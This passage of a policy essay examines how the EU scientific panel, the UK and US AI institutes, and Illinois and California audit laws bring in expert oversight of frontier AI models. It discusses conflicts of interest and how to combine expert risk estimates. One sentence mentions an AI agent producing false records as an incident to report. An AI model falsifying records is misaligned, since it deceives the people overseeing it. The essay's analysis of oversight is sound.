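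The panel's strongest power is to issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the act's strictest duties. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that an alert allows the Commission to demand documents, evaluate the model and request changes.

An alert needs a simple majority of the members, which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are full. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) then gives the AI Office two weeks to decide whether to act. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, so the office can gain time by asking for more information. It can also close the alert, and the regulation doesn't require it to publish its reasons.

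Getting a company's data is harder. The member leading a task needs the support of 20 people, a third of the panel, and the AI Office can still refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate. If it agrees, only the lead member and the task's contributors, normally two, may see the data. At least 28 of the 31 people voting for an alert might therefore have to rely on three colleagues to describe the evidence. Restricting access protects trade secrets, but it makes the choice of those three very important. The Commission chooses them in consultation with the chair.

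The Commission pays members for tasks that the AI Office requests. Members may also prepare alerts on their own initiative, but the regulation doesn't provide a fee for that work, so they would apparently have to do it in their spare time.

### Offices in Britain, Washington and California

The UK AI Security Institute hires researchers as government staff instead of relying on part-time advisers. They can run long experiments and build their own tests, and developers have given them access to models before release. Some gained their expertise at the companies whose models they now test. For example, Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

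The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency with long experience of measurement. When the Commerce Department gave the centre its present name in June 2025, it told staff to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. That brief is sensible for a security agency, but it gives the centre little reason to hire mental health experts such as psychiatrists.

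California's SB 53 directs incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which usually prepares for disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. The office knows how to coordinate hospitals and police after an explosion, but deciding whether an AI agent's false records show increased catastrophic risk takes different skills. SB 53 doesn't require the office to employ anyone who has them. In Illinois, the emergency agency and attorney general must review developers' reports and may review reports from the public, but the reporting section of the state's act sets no qualifications for the reviewers.

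### Outside assessors in Illinois and California

States can also rely on outside assessors, as Illinois will with its mandatory audits. California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate assessors without requiring developers to hire one. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of "independent verification organizations", which the state will designate. AB 1405 requires auditors to register if they check AI systems' compliance with state law. The table draws on the Illinois act, GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

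| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer hire an assessor? | Yes, every year, if it is a large frontier developer | No | No |
| Main date | Audits begin on 1 January 2028 | The state must publish its criteria by 1 January 2028 | Auditors must register from 1 January 2029 |
| Qualifications | Demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting specialists in frontier model safety | Skill in assessing AI risks, and staff with enough technical expertise | A team that together has the knowledge and skills the audit needs |
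| Who pays? | The developer, but the fee can't depend on the result | The assessed company may pay market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result | The law allows reasonable pay but doesn't say who provides it |
| Barred conflicts | A financial interest of either party in the other | Dependence on the assessed company, or control by it over the conclusions | Interests likely to impair independence, auditing one's own work, and seeking a job with the company during the audit |

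AB 1405 also bars an auditor from assigning anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the audited company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Licensed accountants are exempt from the law's own independence and competence rules if they follow their profession's standards. Those standards cover competence, but they were written mainly for financial accounts.

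The Illinois auditor checks only whether the developer has complied with the part of the act on safety frameworks and transparency reports. The framework must cover how the company identifies critical safety incidents, so the auditor could find that Larch's developer had ignored its own procedure. But the framework concerns catastrophic risk, so an auditor could approve it without considering the lonely man.

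The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of AB 1405. According to Citizen Portal, its representative Laura Bennett called the bill premature because nobody had objective standards for judging an AI auditor's quality. The final law only partly addresses this concern, since auditors must follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". SB 813 may help, because the state must publish its criteria for verification organisations a year before AB 1405's registration duty begins. Waiting for perfect standards would have left companies free to hire anyone who claimed to be an AI auditor.

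### When the experts come from the companies

Many people who know how a frontier model behaves before release learned it by working for a developer. Miles Brundage, a member of the EU's panel, worked at OpenAI until 2024. The EU's rules allow such past employment because they bar members from having jobs or contracts with AI providers only from when they apply until their term ends.

An earlier draft required experts to have no conflict of interest at all, but the final version requires only independence from AI providers, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025). The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights group, had argued that the panel should avoid even the appearance of a conflict (*Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel*, 2024). ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific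 panel* adds that AI companies have spent so heavily on think tanks and universities that the Commission can't manage these conflicts. It also warns that companies could overturn decisions in court if the panel isn't impartial.

The council is right that a professor can depend on a developer without working for one. But a rule that excluded everyone whose department has taken a company's money might leave too few people who understand the models. Whether such a rule is needed depends on how well other remedies work. Suppose Nadia, a safety researcher, left Larch's developer 13 months ago, still owns $400,000 of its shares and would like to work there again one day.

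A disclosure form would reveal most of this. Applicants to the EU's panel must declare jobs, consultancy and research funding from the past five years, including funding for their institution, and shares worth more than €10,000 in any one company. They must also declare relevant interests of close relatives, and the Commission publishes the forms of those it appoints. Nadia's shares would not automatically disqualify her. The Commission could reject her, appoint her without restrictions, or appoint her but keep her out of certain meetings and votes. Publishing a conflict doesn't remove it, so keeping her out of votes about Larch would do more than disclosure alone.

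A cooling-off period would do less. California's 12-month period has already passed for Nadia, and her shares are as valuable to her as before. AB 1405's separate ban on financial interests would probably exclude her. The Illinois ban applies to the third party that the developer hires, so if that third party is a firm that employs Nadia, the audit report might only have to list her shares as a conflict. A five-year wait would weaken her ties, but by then her knowledge would be several generations of models out of date. The public would lose much less expertise if she were required to sell the shares instead.

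Nadia's hope of returning is also a conflict of interest. Earlier versions of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, and the California Assembly's committee analysis described amendments to further restrict moves between auditors and the companies they audit. The final law bars job talks only during the audit, so Nadia could sign a favourable report on Friday and apply to the company on Monday. Restoring the 12-month ban would close this gap without keeping people with recent experience out of auditing.

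Public funding would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Illinois forbids developers from paying auditors for a good result, but each developer still chooses its auditor every year. With about seven companies at the frontier, an audit firm might have three clients and would lose a third of its income if one left, so it would have a reason to please them even without a bonus. The state could instead collect a fee from every developer and assign the auditors itself. Government bodies have their own interests, such as attracting investment, but an assigned auditor would not have to please the company to keep its contract.

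Mixed panels work when the members' interests differ. SB 813 requires the state to form working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Engineers from a rival would gladly point out that Larch's safeguards are weak. But all the companies would benefit from a lenient standard, so their rivalry would do little to prevent one. The engineers could give evidence and answer questions while people without a stake in the outcome vote. The same rule should apply to the lonely man's sister if she is suing the developer.

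An independent expert without data can only comment on what the company has published. The Illinois act gives auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, but lets developers require them to work on site and restrict their notes. These limits are reasonable for model weights, but they would make it hard to study psychological harm, which requires labelling thousands of conversations and checking the labels later. An auditor could write a program to label and analyse the conversations, run it on the developer's computers, and take away only totals. This would also protect users' privacy, but somebody would still have to read a sample of conversations to check the program's labels.

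### How far to trust expert judgement

Experts without conflicts of interest can still be wrong. Specialists greatly overestimated how well novices with AI models would do in the laboratory trial, and prominent researchers disagree about whether an existential catastrophe from AI is nearly certain or nearly impossible.

Experts are more reliable when they quickly find out whether they were right. A security tester knows within days whether she broke into a system, and a doctor often sees whether a patient recovers. Nobody gets that kind of feedback when estimating how likely an AI model is to help cause a pandemic. A regulator can therefore rely more on a virologist's view of which laboratory step is hardest than on her estimate of how many terrorists will attempt it.

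When estimates differ widely, the way they are combined can decide the outcome. Suppose a law says that no model may add more than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a certain attack. Five experts estimate how much Larch adds: 1 in 10 million, 1 in 1 million, 1 in 1 million, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000.

| Way of combining the estimates | Result | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Median (the middle estimate) | 1 in 1,000,000 | Yes |
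| Average after dropping the highest and lowest | 1 in 250,000 | Yes |
| Average of all five | About 1 in 4,900 | No, about 20 times too high |

One expert accounts for nearly all of the last figure. She may be an alarmist, or she may be the only one of the five who has seen intelligence about a group planning such an attack. The regulator should ask her to explain before combining the estimates. It should also choose the method for combining them in advance, so that an official can't pick whichever result suits a decision he has already made.

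The EU's majority rule has a similar effect to the median, since the panel issues an alert only if more than half its members support one. With eight fields on the panel, most members voting on a biological danger will specialise in something else. A warning from four virologists could fail because 30 colleagues were unsure. The panel could publish such minority opinions, with any secrets removed, so that the AI Office would at least know about them.

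Unreliable estimates are a good reason to make expert-set limits temporary. Legislators should still consult experts, because they would have even less to go on if they guessed on their own. A regulator could publish the range of estimates behind each limit, say what evidence would change the limit, and let it expire after a year unless somebody justifies it again. Developers need some stability to plan their tests, so the regulator could fix the date of each review and make emergency changes only when new evidence points to serious danger.

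The psychiatrist's two-week rule is easier to check than a forecast about pandemics. After a year, clinicians could review patients admitted to hospital with delusions that a chatbot had encouraged. If a third of them had reached hospital within ten days, without attempting suicide, the rule would not have counted them, and the committee could shorten the period or count any emergency admission.
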